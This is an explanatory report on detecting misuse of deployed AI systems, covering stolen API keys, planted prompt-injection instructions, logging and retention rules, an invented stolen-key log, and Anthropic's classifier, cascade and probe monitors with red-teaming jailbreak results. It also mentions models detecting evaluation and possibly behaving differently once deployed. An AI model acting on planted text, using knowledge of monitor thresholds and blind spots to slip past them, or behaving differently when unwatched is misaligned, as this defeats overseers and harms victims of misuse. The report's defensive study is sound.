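# Monitoring, auditing and incident reporting for deployed AI systems as protection against misuse

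## Who misuses deployed AI systems, and who is able to notice

Companies sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models as an online service. A customer opens an account, sends text or files and gets an answer. In newer products the model also runs programs, browses the web and works inside other software for the customer. Some people, not all of them customers, use these services for fraud, computer break-ins and surveillance. Misuse is the use of an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, by its user or by an outsider who has gained access to it or influence over it. Companies and authorities use monitoring, auditing and incident reporting to try to notice misuse of deployed systems and act on it.

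A provider is an organisation that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, such as OpenAI with its GPT models or Anthropic with its Claude models. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, such as a bank with an internal assistant or a software firm whose product passes users' questions to another organisation's model. Between the two there is often a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, which runs the provider's model in its own data centres and sells access to it.

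### Three kinds of misuse

In the simplest case, the customer misuses the system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations until Anthropic banned their accounts.

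An outsider can also work through somebody else's account. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a secret string that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and for a month ran the whole campaign on stolen keys. A thief can resell a stolen key or use it for computing at the victim's expense, and is harder to identify because the provider's records attribute everything to the key's rightful owner. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes intruders who similarly take over a customer's cloud identity and sell model access to others while the account holder pays the charges.

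The third kind of misuse requires no account on the system. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence an attacker plants in a document or web page can act as a command. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company selling AI products. The instructions caused the environment to reveal its credentials, including the company's API keys for several providers, and the attacker used those keys for further break-ins.

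How a provider should respond to misuse depends on who is at fault. Closing the account stops a criminal customer. If someone stole the customer's key, closing the account also cuts off the victim. If the harm began with planted text, the account may belong to someone who did nothing unusual.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Providers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines why that is not enough, drawing on a review of 87 papers and on consultations with outside experts and federal agencies on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Part of the reason is that a controlled environment cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Some models have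 also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed. The paper defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it has gone at least partly into operation. It divides monitoring into six categories (functionality, operational, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts), and misuse falls mainly under security.

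*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out that a system's performance may change when someone connects it to another tool, such as a web browser, and that many of its uses are impossible to anticipate. Misuse adds a further difficulty, because a test of a model's answers cannot show who will ask the questions. A company's own security tester and a criminal may use the same words to ask for help finding weak points in a login page. OpenAI's guide to its safeguards against hacking, *Cybersecurity checks*, acknowledges that they occasionally flag legitimate security research.

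Attackers also adapt by looking for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer despite its safeguards, and by building software around the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software frameworks that others had written for authorised security testing, and a provider cannot test its model against such frameworks before they exist.

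Finally, the product itself changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, advises developers to test a model again whenever its training, architecture, tool use or method of release changes materially. The advice is for downloadable models, but a provider that keeps updating a hosted service has the same problem.

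### Following one request

Suppose a small software firm sells a coding assistant, and a user asks it to look for weaknesses in a website. The firm's application adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that rents out models from several developers. Bedrock runs the model and returns the answer. At least three organisations are involved, including the software firm, AWS and the model's developer, and each knows something different.

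The deployer, here the software firm, knows the most about the user. It has the user's login and perhaps payment details, and it can read whole conversations if it stores them, though it may never look at them. It cannot see what the same person does in other companies' products, or whether other firms are receiving the same suspicious request.

AWS knows which account pays, and the text passes through its machines, but its operators generally have no access to that text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the exceptions, which depend on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if its automatic checks mark it as suspicious. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read the suspicious part. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder, which in this example is the software firm,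 not the user who made the request.

A model's provider may see very little of a request sent through another company's cloud platform. Amazon Bedrock runs each provider's models in AWS accounts that the provider cannot access, and AWS does not share the text it retains with providers. An earlier version of its documentation allowed AWS to give them anonymised statistics from its checks, but no prompts or answers. Microsoft's arrangement for OpenAI's models was similar in early 2025. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee replying to a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, wrote that Microsoft stored the text for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access it.

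If the software firm buys directly from the provider, the provider sees much more. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of its automatic checks. But OpenAI sees only which firm sent a request, not which user, unless the firm attaches a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. The firm can scramble this code so that it doesn't reveal a name or address. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. If suspicious hacking activity passes a set threshold and the firm hasn't used identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation rather than only the affected user.

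Some customers have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider deletes the content of each request after answering it. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. A provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare the request with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns show up only across many requests. Anthropic has therefore required 30-day retention for its strongest models since June 2026, on every platform that offers them.

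Who could see the data under that requirement also changed quickly. At first AWS made customers who wanted these models agree to share data with the provider. The security firm Securosis objected that AWS had given no warning, and that AWS and Anthropic gave different answers about where the data would be. By October AWS was keeping the data to itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a further arrangement, announced in September, in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automatic systems analyse them, and any warning goes to the customer's staff. This seems well suited to detecting stolen keys, which Anthropic says is hard to do without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. It would be much less useful if the customer itself were the offender, because the customer would receive the warning. The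 programme is for eligible businesses, many of them large and regulated, where the offender is probably more likely to be a thief or a single rogue employee than the business itself.

No single party has all the information about a case of misuse. The deployer can recognise the user, the provider is best placed to notice the same pattern across many deployers, and the reseller may be the only one with the text of the exchanges. The victim of a fraud may notice the harm before any of them but have no way to tell that a model was involved.

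### Where the chain ends: open-weight models

All of this assumes that the model runs on a computer owned by somebody who could monitor its use. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used, because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are available to the public. If the software firm ran such a model on its own server, only the firm could notice misuse, and if the offender ran it at home, nobody would be in a position to notice.

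Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from an organisation that publishes open-weight models, acknowledge that once the weights are out, the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse, trace a particular misuse to its source or take the weights back. Users can also remove the safeguards, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where the provider's monitoring would make the search harder.

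How much this matters depends on how good the open models are and who can run them. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest ones need so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors, but they also note that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. According to Martin's report, the NCSC attributes the recent attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Use through an illegal reseller leaves traces in some provider's records, though under another customer's name, while use of an open model on the attacker's own machine leaves none. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. If that is still roughly right, monitoring a closed model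 limits misuse of a given ability for some months, after which offenders can get something comparable from an open model that no provider monitors.

Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored. A cloud company that hosts one for others can screen its use as it would for any other model, although AWS does not store suspicious traffic for OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, as it does for most other OpenAI models. Developers can watch modified versions that people post publicly, or use abuse of comparable closed systems to infer what is probably happening with downloaded models. Tse and colleagues recommend both but say that neither fully makes up for the lost visibility. A developer can also delay releasing the weights. GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners and then to a hosted service, and its developer published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

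### What a case passes through

Where someone can monitor how a system is used, a case of misuse goes through a series of steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The coding assistant's request is again the example.

Noticing misuse begins with a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system received, produced and did. Without one, nobody can later establish what the user asked or whether the model complied.

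Live screening happens while the user waits. A classifier, a model trained to judge whether text is harmful, examines the user's request together with the main model's answer. Some systems instead use a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations rather than its text. If the result is bad enough, the system flags the exchange or the account for blocking or review. A flag can be wrong, since a user who appears to be attacking a website may own it.

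After-the-fact review takes place once the system has answered and covers stored activity, often across many conversations. One request to examine a website is little evidence of misuse, but forty in a night, each for a different company's site, would look suspicious. Zero data retention makes this kind of review difficult.

If reviewers conclude that the misuse is real, the provider responds by warning the deployer, blocking the individual user or closing the account. In a serious case, it may tell the victims or the police.

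The provider may then have to report the incident. When Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024, companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require some developers to report certain serious incidents to an authority. Because a company can report only what it has noticed, reporting depends on the earlier steps.

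An audit is a structured check, against stated criteria, of whether safeguards and procedures exist and work, rather than an examination of individual cases. An auditor of the coding assistant might send it requests that should raise a flag, see whether they do, and then ask who read the flag and how long that took.

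## Automatic logs: what is recorded, for how long, and what the record can prove

Investigators usually have to reconstruct misuse from logs after it is over. How well they can do this depends mostly on decisions made months earlier about which fields to record and when to delete them.

### The fields of a useful log

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has written a record-keeping guide for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act. It lists nineteen attributes that records of AI systems often contain, including the user's identity, the time of each action, the model's version and settings, inputs, outputs, alerts and links to other records. Its examples are a tool for promoting employees, an insulin-delivery system and a face-recognition system for work attendance, and the risks it discusses are mostly discrimination and danger to patients. For misuse, an investigator also needs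 to know which API key the sender used and which IP address the request came from.

| Field | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|
| Time | When did each step happen, and in what order? |
| Account and API key | Who pays, and which credential did the sender use? |
| Network origin | From which address did the request arrive? |
| Model version | Which model answered, and with which safeguards? |
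| Input | What did the sender ask for, and with what stated purpose? |
| Output | Did the model comply? |
| Tool calls | Which actions did the model request, on which systems, and with what result? |
| Monitor scores | How suspicious did the exchange look at the time, and did the system block it? |

In a chat, the input and output contain nearly everything that happened. An agent is a model that works through a task by making many tool calls, which are requests for the software around it to do something, such as run a program or open a web page. Most of the harm from an agent occurs through these calls.

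Investigators also need some information that the exchanges don't contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should also preserve changes to an agent's task and permissions, along with organisational records such as approvals and the safeguards in place. Without these, an investigator may see that a request got through but not that an engineer had switched off a filter the day before.

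### A worked example: a stolen key

The following log is invented. Suppose the small software firm with the coding assistant buys directly from a provider, and somebody steals the firm's API key. The firm's server is in Dublin, and the firm uses only the provider's cheaper model, here called Model A. The provider's monitor scores each exchange from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score 0.90 or above. All ten lines of the log contain the firm's account number and the same key.

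| Line | Time (UTC) | Origin | Model | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:12:04 | Dublin server | A | User asks why a payment form fails; model suggests a fix | 0.02 |
| 2 | Mon 13:40:51 | Dublin server | A | Model runs the tests on a user's program; two fail | 0.03 |
| 3 | Tue 01:17:22 | Rented server abroad | none | Sender asks which models the key can use | none |
| 4 | Tue 01:19:08 | Rented server abroad | B | Sender asks for a one-word reply and gets it | 0.01 |
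| 5 | Tue 01:26:45 | Rented server abroad | B | Sender describes an "authorised security test" of three websites; model drafts a plan | 0.38 |
| 6 | Tue 01:27:30 | Rented server abroad | B | Tool call: examine Shop X's website; result: login page found | 0.55 |
| 7 | Tue 01:41:12 | Rented server abroad | B | Tool call: try to log in to Shop X; result: success | 0.81 |
| 8 | Tue 01:44:03 | Rented server abroad | B | Tool call: read Shop X's customer table; result: 2,140 rows | 0.88 |
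| 9 | Tue 01:46:37 | Rented server abroad | B | Tool call: connect to Clinic Y; monitor blocks it | 0.94 |
| 10 | Tue 08:58:30 | Dublin server | A | User asks for help with a date format; model answers | 0.02 |

Lines 1 and 2 are the firm's normal business. At 01:17 someone uses the same key from a rented server abroad and requests a list of the models it can use, a request the firm's own software has no reason to make. Two minutes later, the sender tests a model that the firm has never used. This justifies a call to the firm but doesn't prove theft, since firms change hosting companies and developers try out new models at night. If the firm has no such server, the provider can be fairly sure that the key is stolen. The log shows when the thief first used the key on this service, but the theft may have happened weeks before. Line 10 shows that the firm is still using the key in the morning,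 so revoking it will interrupt innocent users too.

The unauthorised use starts at line 3, but the first action against someone else's system is at line 6. In between, the sender claims to have permission for a security test. Such claims are often true, so line 5 scores only 0.38.

The log points to a break-in at Shop X and the loss of 2,140 customer records. The provider should treat this with caution because the agent's tools ran on the thief's server. The log contains what the model requested and what the thief's software sent back, and the thief could have faked or edited those results. Only Shop X's own server records can confirm the break-in. The log also contains one attempt on Clinic Y, which the monitor stopped. The third website appears only in the plan at line 5.

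Some of these conclusions would fail if the log lacked a single field. Without the network origin, lines 3 to 9 would look like the work of someone at the firm, and the provider might ban the victim for attacking a shop. If the log named the account but not the key, a firm with several keys would have to replace them all. Without the tool calls and their results, nobody could tell Shop X that it had lost customer data, or tell Clinic Y that it probably hadn't. Without the outputs, an investigator would know that somebody had asked for an attack plan but not whether the model had supplied one. Shop X needs exact times to find the session in its own records, and the provider's engineers need the model version to check whether the same request would still succeed.

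The scores are evidence about the monitor as well as the thief. A threshold of 0.80 would have stopped the session at line 7, before the thief reached the customer table. If the provider had deleted the scores, it could not tell whether the classifier had given the attack low scores or had scored it high, but still below a threshold that was set too high.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are mainly AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or biometric identification (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, or let the deployer monitor the system in operation. For most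 systems, the article doesn't list specific fields to record. AESIA advises companies to go through each measure in their risk-management plan and decide whether they need a record as evidence.

Remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database, is the exception. Here the log must contain at least the following:

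- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

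This list would help against some misuse but leaves gaps. Suppose an employee with access to such a system uses it to look for a former partner. If the search finds a match, the log will contain the picture and the names of the people who verified the match. If it finds none, the minimum log records only the time of the search and the database used, not whose face the employee was looking for. The list also omits the person who started the search. A deployer worried about misuse by its own staff would need to record more than the minimum.

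Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, may provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The limit to logs under their control matters when one company builds on another's model. The maker of a recruitment tool and the employer using it must each keep the logs they hold, but neither can keep records that exist only at the model's supplier.

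None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Union adopted in July 2026. It kept the wording of the three articles but postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission may also reduce the logging requirements for some AI in regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

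Even after 2027, the articles will not cover most of the misuse in this report. A general chatbot or coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 12 would not have required a log of the session that used the stolen key. The new law gives the Commission's AI Office a more direct power over certain systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to retain any data the Office needs to assess compliance with the Act.

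### How long companies keep the data

For general-purpose models, then, how long the evidence lasts depends mainly on company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the following periods.

| Data | Kept for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring logs for the API | up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic: consumer chats, if the user refuses their use in training | up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: saved chats in business products | until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
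| Anthropic: prompts and answers of its strongest models | at least 30 days by default |
| Anthropic: text of chats flagged for breaking its rules | up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: classifier scores of those chats | up to 7 years |

Thirty days is short for a crime that the victim may first notice on a monthly bill. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month, so a 30-day log would have started losing its earliest entries by the end of the campaign. In the invented example, suppose the software firm questions its bill after five weeks. Under Anthropic's retention periods, the flagged request at line 9 would still exist. Agent software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so line 9 would probably include the steps from line 5 onwards. Lines 3 and 4, the best evidence that a stranger had the key, would be gone.

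After two years only the score would be left. A score of 0.94 without the text proves that a classifier flagged this account on this date. It can help identify a repeat offender, but nobody can use it to check whether the classifier was right.

A company can suspend deletion in a misuse case, but this helps only if someone notices the misuse before the data are deleted. Anthropic, for example, automatically deletes data from its strongest models after the retention period unless the data are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

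### When the provider stores nothing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) assures customers with zero data retention that its staff cannot review their prompts or responses. Some features of OpenAI's service may still store working data for these customers, so "zero" is a slight overstatement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask whether "zero" also covers metadata, technical measurements and safety signals.

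In the example, live screening would still have blocked line 9, but nobody could have established afterwards what happened at lines 5 to 8.

The provider may also keep request metadata without the content, at least for billing. From the time, key, model and volume of each request, it could notice that a firm in Dublin had suddenly started using a model it had not used before at one in the morning. A more careful thief who used Model A during office hours through an Irish server would be much harder to detect.

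Anthropic relaxed its 30-day retention requirement for its strongest models after less than three months. Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the models, and Anthropic had discussed the policy with more than 100 business customers, many of which found it hard to reconcile with their rules on sensitive data. According to Willing, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5.1 with zero retention until Anthropic's system for storing records in the customer's own cloud was ready. Anthropic had called retention necessary for catching sophisticated misuse, so by its own reasoning it accepted weaker monitoring of these customers in the meantime.

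OpenAI is testing a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), either the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. This restores some of the ability to link requests, but the customer still controls the evidence behind the signal. If the customer deletes the text or refuses to share it, OpenAI cannot verify the signal. OpenAI has also reserved the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

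### Minimisation and deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how detailed logs can be and how long companies can keep them. A company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. In many cases it must also delete the data when the person asks, with exceptions, for instance, where another law requires the data or the company needs it for a legal claim. The Digital Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26(6) applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

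Nobody knows in advance which log entries will matter. Sidhu and colleagues note that minimising data can remove the detail needed to trace an incident, while full traceability requires holding more personal data. Replacing names with codes helps only partly, because researchers have repeatedly recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

In the invented log, lines 1, 2 and 10 contain the work of people who did nothing wrong. Line 8 is a more serious problem because, if the thief's software returned the customer table to the model, the provider's log now holds a copy of 2,140 stolen records. Those customers have good reason to want the copy deleted, but it is also the best evidence of what the thief took. The provider could pass the relevant part to Shop X and then keep only the number of rows and a digital fingerprint of the text. It could later use the fingerprint to check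 whether a file found elsewhere was identical.

The GDPR protects personal data, not business secrets as such, and it sets no limit in days on how long data may be stored. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data would violate GDPR requirements for firms in regulated industries is therefore too broad. A bank may well be able to justify keeping a security log for 30 days, but it would have to make that case, and bank secrecy or its contracts with clients may still forbid it.

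A reasonable compromise is to delete the text first and less revealing fields later. Anthropic's retention periods for flagged chats roughly follow this pattern. For ordinary traffic, a provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep the time, key and network address for six months. In the example, this would preserve evidence of the theft, but not of what the thief did. Network addresses can be personal data too, so the longer period would need its own justification.

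### Protecting the record from changes

A log is weak evidence if a suspect could have edited it. AESIA lists integrity and authenticity among the principles of record-keeping, meaning that records should be complete and free of unauthorised changes and should really come from the system in question. One common way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing even one character gives a different code. The system computes the code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

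h(n) = H( h(n−1), r(n) )

Here r(n) is entry number n, H is the hash function and h(n) is the resulting code. If someone deletes line 4 of the example, the code stored with line 5 no longer matches the code recomputed from the remaining lines.

Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every code from that point on. The company therefore needs to deposit the latest code regularly with an outsider, such as its auditor, because a rewritten chain would not match the deposited code. This method reveals alterations but does not prevent them, and it cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it or that the system recorded everything.

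Data-protection law may require a company to delete logged text, but deleting text stored directly in a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put into the chain only a hash of the text combined with a random number. The company can then erase the text and the number without breaking the chain, and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the text.

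Restricting who can read the logs matters as much as protecting them from alteration, because customers' conversations are worth stealing. A provider can let billing staff see times and volumes but no text, let reviewers read the text only after a flag, and log each time anyone reads it. If the records are in the customer's own cloud, the customer sets these rules. An intruder who has taken over that cloud account, rather than just an API key, might then be able to erase the evidence, so the customer needs storage that even its administrators cannot overwrite for a fixed period.

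### Agents and logs at several companies

In the example, Shop X's server recorded a successful login from a rented server. The entry doesn't show that an AI agent was involved or which provider to contact. An agent identifier is meant to provide this information. It is a code that the agent would present to the systems it visits, which they could use to identify the agent and who is responsible for it. Rao and colleagues found that such identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. They mention a proposal to add agent-specific credentials to OAuth 2.0, the usual way for a person to authorise one program to act for them in another.

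A thief who runs the agent on a private server can leave the identifier out. Identifiers should therefore be more useful when an outsider hijacks an honest company's agent with planted text, because that agent would still carry its owner's identifier. Websites could also refuse agents without an identifier, if they could recognise them as agents. Rao and colleagues add that an identifier containing no name may still expose the user once someone combines it with times and details of the agent's activity.

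Without a common identifier, an investigator has to join the logs by hand. The stolen-key case involves at least four logs, held by the provider, the software firm, the company renting out the server and Shop X. The provider's log and the shop's log are likely to share only the time and the network address. If the shop's clock is three minutes slow, the login at line 7 will seem to have happened before the model requested it. If the thief sent the agent's traffic through another machine, the addresses will not match. If the firm had bought its access through a cloud reseller, there would be a fifth log, and the provider might have no text.

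The companies may also be unable to share their logs. According to Rao and colleagues, activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. The log with the shortest retention period may be deleted before the lawyers agree. Common log formats would shorten the technical part of the work, but European and international standards for AI system logging were still in preparation when AESIA published its guide in December 2025.

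## Screening requests and answers as they happen

A live monitor, such as the one that blocked the thief's last request in the stolen-key example, has to examine every exchange on the service. Nearly all are harmless, so even a small cost per exchange and rare errors add up quickly.

One such monitor, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, is trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the chemical-weapon agents that international law controls most strictly. Anthropic reports that the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026)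 describes a successor that needs much less compute. The paper's tests cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results may not carry over to hacking or fraud.

### Judging the answer together with the request

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the model's answer without the request. But an answer such as "Yes, the second one would work better" may reveal little by itself, because it could refer to a paint or a poison.

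The successor uses a single exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. It first checks the request alone. If the request passes, the model starts to answer, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The classifier checks the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the request and everything written so far. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps whatever was already on the screen. The classifier stores its calculations for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to repeat them for each batch.

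In human testing, this change more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses. But the model that now read the answers was larger than the old output classifier, and the whole monitor cost 50% more to run.

### Two stages instead of one

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which determines whether to block them. If the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, the provider uses some extra computation but the user notices nothing, so the threshold for flagging can be low.

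Let c1 be the cost of running the small classifier on one exchange, c2 the cost of running the large one, and f the fraction of exchanges that the small classifier passes on. The average cost per exchange is then

C = c1 + f·c2

In the version the team tested, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c2 set to 1, this gives C = 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or about 77%, of the total, which is the share the paper reports.

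By this formula, running the large classifier on everything takes 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. The paper reports a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from replacing the large classifier with a newer one. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the formula's 2.3.

Under the formula, compute would fall only from 0.433 to 0.333 even if the small classifier passed on nothing. Reducing the compute used by the first stage would save much more.

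The weakness of a cascade is that the large classifier never examines anything the small one lets through. If the small classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the large one confirms 95% of those, together they catch only about 90%. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

### Probes

The activations that a probe reads are intermediate numbers. A language model produces thousands of them for each token and normally discards them after use. For the token at position t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

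p(t) = σ( Wᵀψ(t) + b )

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at that token, joined from all layers of the model. W is a list of weights of the same length, learned in training, and Wᵀψ(t) is the weighted sum of the activations. The constant b shifts this sum up or down. The function σ turns the total, called the logit, into a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95 and −3 becomes about 0.05.

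A single token is weak evidence. The name of a poison may produce a high logit in a harmless history lesson, and if one high logit were enough, the system would cut the lesson off. In training, the probe therefore averages its logits over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token has a logit of 6 and the other fifteen have −4, the average is about −3.4, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 3%. If all sixteen had a logit of 2, the probability would be 88%. In operation, the probe uses a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

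Training is also harder because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score every point along the way. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm.

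A probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the team estimated that a probe would use about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

The final system uses a probe as its first stage, so c1 is close to zero and the formula becomes C ≈ f·c2. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so C is about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.433, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

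When the probe passes an exchange on to the large classifier, the system bases its final decision on both logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the large classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, a combination of this kind let fewer attacks through than either part alone. The probe and the large classifier also agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did, which suggests that they make different mistakes. The team chose the weights on the same exchanges it used for the comparison, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, though equal weights did nearly as well. However, the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests.

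A probe reads the model's activations, so a deployer that buys access over the internet cannot add one. The deployer has to rely on the provider or use classifiers that read text.

### What the red-teaming showed

Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by paying outsiders to attack it (red-teaming). Participants received eight forbidden questions about weapons and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work across them. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points on a checklist of relevant details as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers classed a method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability".

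| Version | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

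The apparent improvement in the last row rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no stronger than the rebuilt old design, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 15% of the time. For the last two versions, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their checklists. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

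Four methods defeated the old design on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One method did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No participant did so against the two-stage cascade, but according to the paper, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Because outside experts did break the cascade, this result is good evidence that finding a universal jailbreak for the final system takes a lot of work, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

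The paper's headline figure of a fortyfold reduction in computation compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, the version that used the most computation. Compared with the rebuilt old design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the final system's added computation at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Most of the fall in refusals seems to come from something other than probes and cascades, perhaps better training or different thresholds. The 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and the final system flagged 0.05% in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. But the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

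Even a good classifier can fail because of bugs in the software around it. The team found that such bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and it recommends testing the whole system end to end.

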